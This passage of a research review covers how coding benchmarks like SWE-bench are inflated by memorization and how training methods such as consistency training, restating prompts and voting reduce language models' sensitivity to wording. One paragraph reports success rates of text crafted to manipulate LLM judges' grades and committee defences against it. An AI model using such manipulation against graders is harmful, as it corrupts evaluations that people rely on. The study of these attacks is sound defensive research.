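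Developers usually name files after their contents, so a model that knows a project well could also work out where a feature belongs without remembering the particular bug. The seven other repositories, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, partly control for this because models have probably seen them often too. But Liang and colleagues do not compare the size or layout of these repositories with those in SWE-bench, and file names may be harder to guess in some projects.

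Liang and colleagues infer two kinds of memory, one of specific benchmark problems and one of the 12 repositories in general. Their results support the first more strongly. If general familiarity with the repositories were a large advantage, models should do better on newer issues from them than on issues from other projects, but the averages are almost the same. Newer issues could also be harder because developers moved or renamed files after the model's training data was collected.

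In a second test, the researchers deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the output that matched the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the other Python projects.

The most direct evidence of memorization comes from OpenAI, which used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the issue and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from one of the changed files word for word.

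### Changing the names in a repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified depend on memory, which a model's ability to recite a fix does not show. They disguised the repositories by reordering and rewriting code, then measured how many problems agents could still solve. Tests confirmed that the altered code behaved as before and still contained the bug.

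| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Files, functions and classes renamed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Functions reordered within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the bug rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, while new names lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. But names also carry meaning. In one example, QuerySet, a class that handles database queries, becomes LedgerSuite. A programmer who had never seen the project would probably also find the original name more helpful.

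To check whether the disguise made the problems themselves harder, the researchers applied it to 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. But if the disguise had reduced successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

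Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, changed only the file paths, replacing them with meaningless codes. The agents could still search the code and open any file. The table shows how often each system's first choice was a file that needed fixing, out of 193 SWE-bench problems:

| System | Original paths | Meaningless paths |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 188 | 188 |
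| GPT-4.1-mini | 142 | 92 |
| Moatless, using GPT-4o | 143 | 131 |
| Agentless, using GPT-4o | 135 | 0 |

Agentless chooses likely files from a directory listing before it reads any code, while Moatless relies more on searching the code. Both use the same model, so brittleness depends heavily on the software around it. GPT-6.1 Sol did not need informative file paths, although it may have recognised the code inside the files.

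Some issues also make the problem easy for an agent with no memory of it. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) found solutions written in the text or comments of some issues. *BenchChecker* (2026) found that 35 of the 61 solved problems it examined had issues describing a specific case that triggers the bug. *RepoMirage* (2026) reported that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it solved. Clues in the issues could help explain this, though memory of the problems would produce the same behaviour.

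### Bug reports rewritten as developers' requests

In *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote benchmark issues as informal requests, using patterns from developers' real interactions with assistants. Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out in *RealSWE* (2026) that this rewriting changed several features of each issue at once. A lower score could therefore come from unfamiliar wording or missing details. Kim and colleagues designed their own test to separate the two.

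The study first examined 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. About 88% of the requests stated only the problem, sometimes with minor context such as a link, compared with 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. The requests were also much less formal. Length differed less, with requests averaging 1,427 characters and the benchmarks' issues averaging between 1,672 and 2,776.

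The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to divide 381 benchmark issues into kinds of information and rewrite them in a casual style, keeping code and error messages intact. An invented bug report shows the difference between changing the style and removing information:

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Formal report | Saving the form with an empty date raises a ValueError. Expected behaviour: the form is saved with today's date. |
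| Casual, same information | saving the form with no date crashes with a ValueError, it should just use today's date |
| Casual, problem only | saving the form with no date crashes with a ValueError, fix it |

For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues matched the mix of information in real requests. Every model solved fewer problems, with an average drop of 6.4 points:

| Model | Original issues | Realistic requests | Drop |
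|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 4.0 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, but its lead over Qwen3.7 Plus on the realistic requests was only half a point.

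Kim and colleagues next removed one kind of information at a time from the 192 bug reports. These are the average results for the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models:

| Request | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original report | 56.2% |
| Casual style, all information | 56.2% |
| Without links and other minor details | 54.5% |
| Also without details of the user's system | 55.2% |
| Also without steps to reproduce the bug | 54.4% |
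| Also without the desired behaviour | 46.4% |

Changing only the style of the bug reports had no effect on average and no significant effect on any model. Removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered performance by 8 points. A skilled programmer who received the last version of the invented report would face the same difficulty, because the form could save today's date, leave the date blank or ask the user to enter one. All three stop the crash, but the second and third would fail tests written for the first. This part of the drop is not brittleness, because the change removed information needed for the answer.

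The study did not have programmers attempt the shortened requests, so it cannot show how much of the missing information a person would have inferred from the code. It also left out the strongest models of 2026.

Memorization may have made the drop smaller than it would be on private code, because a model that has memorized a fix can supply details the request leaves out. In one SWE-bench problem, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the issue does not clearly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and inferred that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

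Such gaps are common even in the original benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which leaves only 15 failures, so it must have solved at least 67 of those 82. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, but a score this high on faulty problems is hard to attribute to programming skill alone.

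### Results on new and private code

Testing models on new problems can reduce the influence of memorization, as freshly written maths problems did for GSM8K. SWE-rebench collects recent GitHub issues for this purpose. On issues from January and February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% and GPT-5.2 solved 64.4%, according to AI Productivity. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% at about that time. Recent issues may also be harder than the old ones, so the gap of about 16 points does not directly measure memorization.

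SWE-Bench Pro provides a closer comparison between public and private code. Its private set has 276 problems from 18 companies' own codebases, which Scale Labs obtained through partnerships with startups. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that in 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public problems and 17.8% of the private ones. In newer results, which the software vendor Morph copied from Scale's leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 43.4% of the private problems, 15.7 points below its public score. Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on both sets, with a gap of 10.0 points between the two sets.

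These figures don't show that the gap has narrowed. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22% lower on private code than on public code, and GPT-5.4 scored 27% lower. The comparison is rough, because the private scores have margins of error of up to 6 points and Scale changed the software that runs the agents. Performance on private code has still improved greatly, since GPT-5.4's score on private code is almost twice Claude Opus 4.1's score on public code.

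The public scores have also become less reliable. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from OpenAI, reports that the best public score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are faulty and no longer recommends the benchmark.

Some newer benchmarks use tasks that experts wrote from scratch. One of them, DeepSWE, gives agents brief requests for changes that nobody had made to the real projects. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash solved 5%, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 led a revised version of the benchmark with 72.3%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was within a percentage point of it.

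Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested the newest models on 100 such tasks in 87 projects, and kept 76 of the tasks private. The typical request has 148 words, while the typical solution changes 471 lines of code. Agents receive partial credit for meeting some of the requirements. Each model attempted every task five times:

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time |
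|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |

The gap between these scores and 97% on SWE-bench Verified does not measure the effect of unfamiliarity, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found difficult. Most of the underlying projects are also public, so models have probably seen much of the code. Missing requirements are unlikely to have caused the low scores, because the rules for task writers forbade tasks that depended on facts missing from both the request and the repository.

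The last two columns also show how inconsistent agents can be on identical input. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38 of the 100 tasks on some attempts but not others.

### Recovering from a misread request

An agent can correct many misunderstandings by running code. If it edits the wrong file, the original error will still appear when it repeats the steps that triggered it. If it guesses a function name that doesn't exist, Python will raise an error. In one example from Chen, Yang and colleagues, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, in 37 actions. After the researchers disguised the repository, the agent needed 217 actions to explore the files and reproduce the problem, but it arrived at the same fix. Over 80% of the additional actions in that study were exploration rather than editing or testing.

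Some models may be more robust than others because they explore more. With all four changes, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 46 to 100 actions per problem and lost 6.0 points, while GPT-5.4-mini went from 11 to 20 and lost 11.2. But the two models also differ in other ways, and in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* the number of steps in an attempt had almost no relation to its score.

Running the code cannot reveal a misunderstanding that produces no error. In the invented date example, a form that saves a blank date runs without crashing and may pass every test the agent can see. Only the user knows that it should have saved today's date. This may be why agents in Kim and colleagues' study gained little from taking extra steps. Six of the seven models took slightly more steps on the realistic requests, yet all seven solved fewer problems.

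Agents can ask the user for information that the code does not contain. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from SWE-bench Verified issues and let agents ask a simulated user about them. Agents performed up to 74% better with this interaction than without it, but the models struggled to recognise which requests were incomplete. Users also can't answer every question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) argues that a question is useful only if its answer affects the result and the person who reported the problem is likely to know it.

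Developers often correct agents without being asked. In *SWE-chat*, the most common kind of user kept the same goal throughout a session while repeatedly correcting the agent's work. But agents do not always use such corrections well. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) added new requirements to a task in stages and told agents which checks they had failed. Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct within two revisions. Even when an agent repaired the reported fault, another of the user's requirements remained unmet 20.9% of the time, because the agent had never finished it or a later edit had broken it.

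## Training and inference methods that reduce brittleness

A coding agent can recover from some misreadings because error messages expose them. A model that answers a question once gets no such feedback, so it must either be less sensitive to wording or take extra steps before it answers. Researchers have tried both, and each remedy also gives evidence about what causes brittleness. For example, if correcting a question's spelling restores the right answer, the model already had the necessary knowledge.

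### Training on varied text

If brittleness comes from training on too few wordings, training on more should help even with wordings that were not in the training data. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested this in *Prompt-Robust Language Models* on four open models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each model on 48 datasets and tested it on 11 from other kinds of task. The baseline models were trained with one prompt template per dataset, and the others with all usable templates, typically 4 to 12.

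The scores in this table are Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that a reply shares, in order, with the expected answer.

| Model | One template, average | One template, worst | Varied templates, average | Varied templates, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.514 | 0.308 | 0.554 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.634 | 0.416 | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.479 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.310 |
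| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.642 | 0.458 |

For three of the models, varied templates raised both the average score and the score on the worst template, so the gain carried over to new tasks with their own templates. Using every template also means more training, which accounted for part of the gain. When the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B five passes over the single-template data, its score on the worst template rose to 0.354, a gain almost half as large as the one from varied templates.

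Training on varied templates lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance on its worst template. Sadrieh and Štefánik point out that this model already did well with one template and had less to gain, but that does not explain why its performance fell. Across all the methods they tried, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40 to 57% of performance. Too little variety in the training templates can therefore be only part of the cause of this gap, at least in models of this size.

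The grouping of templates also affected the results. Training adjusts a model in small steps, each calculated from a batch of examples. When a batch contained every template for the same example, the adjustments from different templates had conflicting signs for 57 to 64% of parameters. Using one template per batch avoided this conflict and gave the most reliable results on the two smallest models. But their worst-template scores were slightly higher with mixed batches (0.452 against 0.449, and 0.379 against 0.363), so the conflict seems to have limited overall accuracy more than robustness.

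*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that models trained on heavily perturbed instructions tended to do better on both noisy and standard prompts. Training on one narrow kind of change is less promising. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on maths problems with one added clause, it got worse at problems with two added clauses.

### Consistency training

Ordinary training on varied text rewards a model for the right answer under each wording separately. Consistency training also compares the model's responses to different wordings and penalises any difference. A common form minimises the loss

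L = L_task + λ KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′)),

where x is the original input and x′ is the perturbed one. The task loss, L_task, is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of answer probabilities are:

KL = Σ p(a|x) ln(p(a|x)/p(a|x′)),

where the sum covers every possible answer a. It is zero when the two sets are identical. The number λ sets how much a difference costs compared with a wrong answer.

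The penalty contains no information about which answer is correct, so a model can satisfy it by being consistently wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the task loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer to the original question:

| Model | p, original | p, reworded | Task loss | KL | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but inconsistent | 90% | 60% | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 4.63 |
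| Consistently wrong | 10% | 10% | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Consistently right | 90% | 90% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With λ = 20, the consistently wrong model has a lower loss than the model that usually gets both versions right. A consistently right model still has the lowest loss, but training may not find that solution if the model can't solve the task.

Sadrieh and Štefánik tested PPCL, a method whose penalty is a symmetric variant of KL divergence and which applies the task loss to both wordings. Results for Qwen3-0.6B were stable with penalty weights between 0.1 and 10. At a weight of 100, the average score on new tasks fell from 0.51 to 0.35, and the gap between the best and worst templates widened from 0.28 to 0.34.

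Even with a sensible weight, PPCL rarely did better than training on varied templates. It gave both Llama models the most similar answer probabilities across templates on the kinds of task they had trained on, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. The models had apparently learned to treat particular prompts alike without learning that wording in general should not matter. In one exception, PPCL had the best average and worst-template accuracy when the researchers scored Llama-3.1-8B by the most probable permitted answer. They tested no other method of its type and tuned PPCL's weight only on the two smallest models.

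Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, used consistency training without any correct answers:

1. The model labels each example under every template.
2. If more than half of the templates produce the same label, that label becomes the training target for all of them.
3. A penalty pulls the answer probabilities of the other templates towards those of the templates that chose the majority label most confidently.

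They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 11 classification datasets and measured agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same label. They also measured F1, which here combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true cases found. The table compares average changes from the original model, in points:

| Method | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull all templates towards their average | −0.4 | +1.4 |
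| Train on the majority label only | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| Majority label plus penalty | +11.6 | +8.9 |

Training on the majority label accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It is the same as training on varied templates, except that the labels come from the model itself. The penalty raised F1 by half a point but did not increase agreement.

The improvement carried over to held-out templates and, in most cases, to other datasets. Agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations of training and test data and fell in the other 16, with an average gain of 7.5 points. The average excludes models trained on the three datasets where the method had worked poorly. All the templates came from the same public collection, so the result does not show whether the training would help with typos.

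On one of those three datasets, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's agreement on this task from 59.5% to 65.1%, but F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8 because the majority label was often wrong.

Other methods penalise differences inside the model instead of in its answers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes versions that match activations or attention weights. Li, Wang and colleagues apply the idea to parts of a summary in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026). They argue that two summaries can look similar overall even when one changes a crucial name or conclusion. Their method splits each summary at punctuation marks, matches the pieces by meaning and gives extra weight to the pieces that differ most. It also limits how far fine-tuning can move the model from its starting point.

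Li and colleagues compared it with SMART, an earlier consistency method, on articles altered with typos and deleted words, with synonyms, or with paraphrases. For the small model BART on news articles, they report an average Rouge-L loss of 0.12%, which is 81% lower than SMART's 0.64%. But the three changes behind that average, ignoring sign, were 0.06%, 0.15% and 0.57%, which average 0.26%. The reported 0.12% matches an average in which the two smaller changes are gains that offset part of the 0.57% loss.

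Results elsewhere were mixed. On a second news dataset, the new method lost 1.9% and SMART lost 1.3%. On medical articles, the new method lost less than SMART with Mistral-7B (7.5% against 12.4%), but with the smaller T5 it lost 32% to typos, against SMART's 5%. The new method also did better than SMART when the researchers trained BART on one dataset and tested it on another, though they used the same kinds of change in both. The study gives only relative losses, which can be small even for a model that summarises every article badly. It gives no scores on clean articles and includes no plainly fine-tuned model for comparison.

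Neither kind of training adds computation when the finished model answers a question. Consistency training takes more computation than ordinary training on the same examples, because each step processes at least two versions of an input.

### Restating the question

A model can also try to repair a damaged prompt before using it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, using Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large on three binary classification tasks. They perturbed the instruction, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text", but not the text to be classified. They searched for the typos or replacement words that did the most damage.

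Each loss in this table is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappeared, averaged over models and tasks:

| Remedy | Loss from replaced words | Loss from typos | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | None |
| Substitute more probable words | 18.2% | 11.0% | A search for each instruction |
| Vote over five restatements | 13.0% | 3.7% | Five answers to every question |
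| Align internal representations | 11.3% | 5.3% | Fine-tuning |
| Restate once | 13.0% | 1.6% | One call for each instruction |
| Restate up to five times | 12.5% | 1.5% | Up to five calls for each instruction |
| Restate with a fine-tuned model | 7.2% | 3.0% | Fine-tuning and up to five calls |

Restating the instruction once removed 42% of the average loss, and the fine-tuned version removed 59%. Restating also takes little compute when many questions share an instruction, because the model needs to repair it only once. None of the remedies noticeably changed accuracy when the instruction was clean.

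The typo results support the broken-token explanation. Restating the text once removed about four fifths of the loss from typos, so the models could usually work out the misspelled words but did not do so reliably while classifying text. Substituting more probable words made performance worse, which is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar wording is harmful only because it is improbable, although some substitutions may have changed the meaning.

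Replaced words were harder to repair, and some replacements had damaged the instruction itself. One of the worked examples in the restating prompt turns "the given pair of sentences" into "the made coupling of condemns", which would also confuse a human reader. Part of the loss from replaced words therefore comes from missing information, which a restatement can only guess.

It is unclear how well restating would work on other kinds of changes to an instruction. The prompt told the model that the instruction might have been attacked and showed it examples of attacked instructions paired with repaired versions. The fine-tuned version learned from 2,900 such pairs, some from the same library that supplied the test instructions. Agrawal and colleagues leave paraphrases and larger models to future work.

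### Voting over wordings

If a model's errors depend on wording, asking the same question in several ways and taking the most common answer should cancel some of them. Suppose three answers are independent and each has a probability p of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.8, this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Seven independent answers would reach 96.7%.

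Real answers are rarely independent, because a model that finds a question hard in one wording usually finds it hard in others. In each row below, a single answer is right 80% of the time on average, and each question has two possible answers:

| How the errors are distributed | Single answer | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every question is right 80% of the time | 80% | 89.6% |
| Half are always right, half are right 60% of the time | 80% | 82.4% |
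| 80% are always right, 20% are always wrong | 80% | 80% |
| 75% are always right, 25% are right 20% of the time | 80% | 77.6% |

Voting helps only when the model usually gets a question right. When the model is usually wrong, voting makes an error more likely, as in the last row. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-3.5 did worse on one factual benchmark with a majority vote over different wordings than with the original questions. When there are more than two possible answers, wrong votes may split among several options, which makes voting more useful.

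In Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, a vote over five restatements removed 33% of the average loss, less than a single restatement did. All five came from the same damaged instruction, so they could all contain the same misreading. The researchers also sampled them with more randomness than the single restatement, which may have introduced more errors.

Combining different models can reduce brittleness because their errors may be less alike. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this on models that grade other models' replies, using text designed to manipulate the grade. The strongest attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3% against a committee of seven different models. Committees from a single model family gave a much smaller improvement in preliminary tests, which Maloyan attributes to correlated errors.

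Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable model in the study, so this comparison makes the committee look especially effective. The same attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude-3-Opus alone. The committee also needs about seven times as many model calls. The study tested deliberate attacks, and Maloyan cautions that a defence against one kind of change does not necessarily work against another.

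### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model can restate a question, try more than one approach and check its result within a single reply. It should therefore correct errors from an initial misreading, but it cannot recover information that a perturbation has destroyed.

The most direct evidence on whether reasoning reduces brittleness comes from running the same model with and without it. A chain of thought removed most of the instability that meaningless text caused in GPT-4.1. Reasoning also recovered almost all of the loss from typos in Hu and colleagues' tests, which left numbers intact. But it increased GPT-5.4's losses in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where typos could also change the numbers.

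Comparisons between different models are less conclusive because their training differs in more than the length of the reasoning. Reasoning models were more robust than others on medical questions without the correct option and on Shalyt and colleagues' most cluttered algebra problems, but not on every kind of altered algebra problem.

A model can also use distracting statements in its reasoning. If each step has a 1% chance of wrongly using an irrelevant detail, and the model never corrects it, the detail affects 10% of solutions with 10 steps and 39% of solutions with 50. The model can offset this risk by checking its work, so the net effect depends on whether it catches more mistakes than it adds. Distractors still lowered reasoning models' accuracy on *DAGGER*'s Bengali maths problems, and CatAttack's misleading hint raised DeepSeek R1's error rate.

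More reasoning does not always make a model more reliable. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from medium to high used more tokens, which added cost and delay, but did not reduce its worst losses from meaningless text.

### Ignoring a change that matters

A model can become so insensitive to wording that it misses a real change in meaning. For example, a model that ignores "not" will give the same verdict on "Sharks are fish" and "Sharks are not fish", so its accuracy on such pairs will be 50%. Yet it could pass a test made only of typos and paraphrases without changing a single answer. A robustness test therefore also needs small edits that should change the answer.

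Consistency training can teach a model to ignore differences in meaning if its paired inputs don't mean the same thing. Li and colleagues' perturbations include deleting words from an article. If a deletion turns "The drug did not reduce pain" into "The drug did reduce pain", training penalises the model for summarising the opposite findings differently. Careful paraphrasing reduces this risk but does not remove it, because some paraphrases that pass automatic checks still change the meaning.

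Restating and voting carry a similar risk. A model asked to repair a sentence may replace an unusual request with a more common one, much as GPT-4o-mini overlooked the "not" in a question about a tweet's attitude. If most of the restatements lose the same word, a vote will reject the answer to the user's actual question. Agrawal and colleagues' attacks left stopwords unchanged, and lists of stopwords usually include "not", so their results provide little evidence about this problem.

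Maloyan's review of earlier work reports that models that react less to changes in their input generally also capture fewer of the fine distinctions needed for the highest accuracy. Hejabi and colleagues looked for this trade-off inside Qwen2.5-3B, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training brought examples with the same correct label closer together in the model's internal representation, while the distance between the two labels grew slightly, from 0.028 to 0.032, so the model had not merged the two categories. But these measurements are averages over many examples and cannot show whether the model would detect one added word.

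Contrastive training makes a model's internal representations more similar for prompts that mean the same thing and less similar for prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a version called CoIN and measured how well it separated the two kinds of pair on new tasks. When they measured at the answer, with the correct label supplied, CoIN scored 0.74 to 0.79 and no other method scored above 0.063. At the end of the prompt, before any answer, its advantage shrank to at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it separated prompts less well than the best of the simpler methods. CoIN had apparently taught the models to tell the answers apart, which does little to help them choose an answer.
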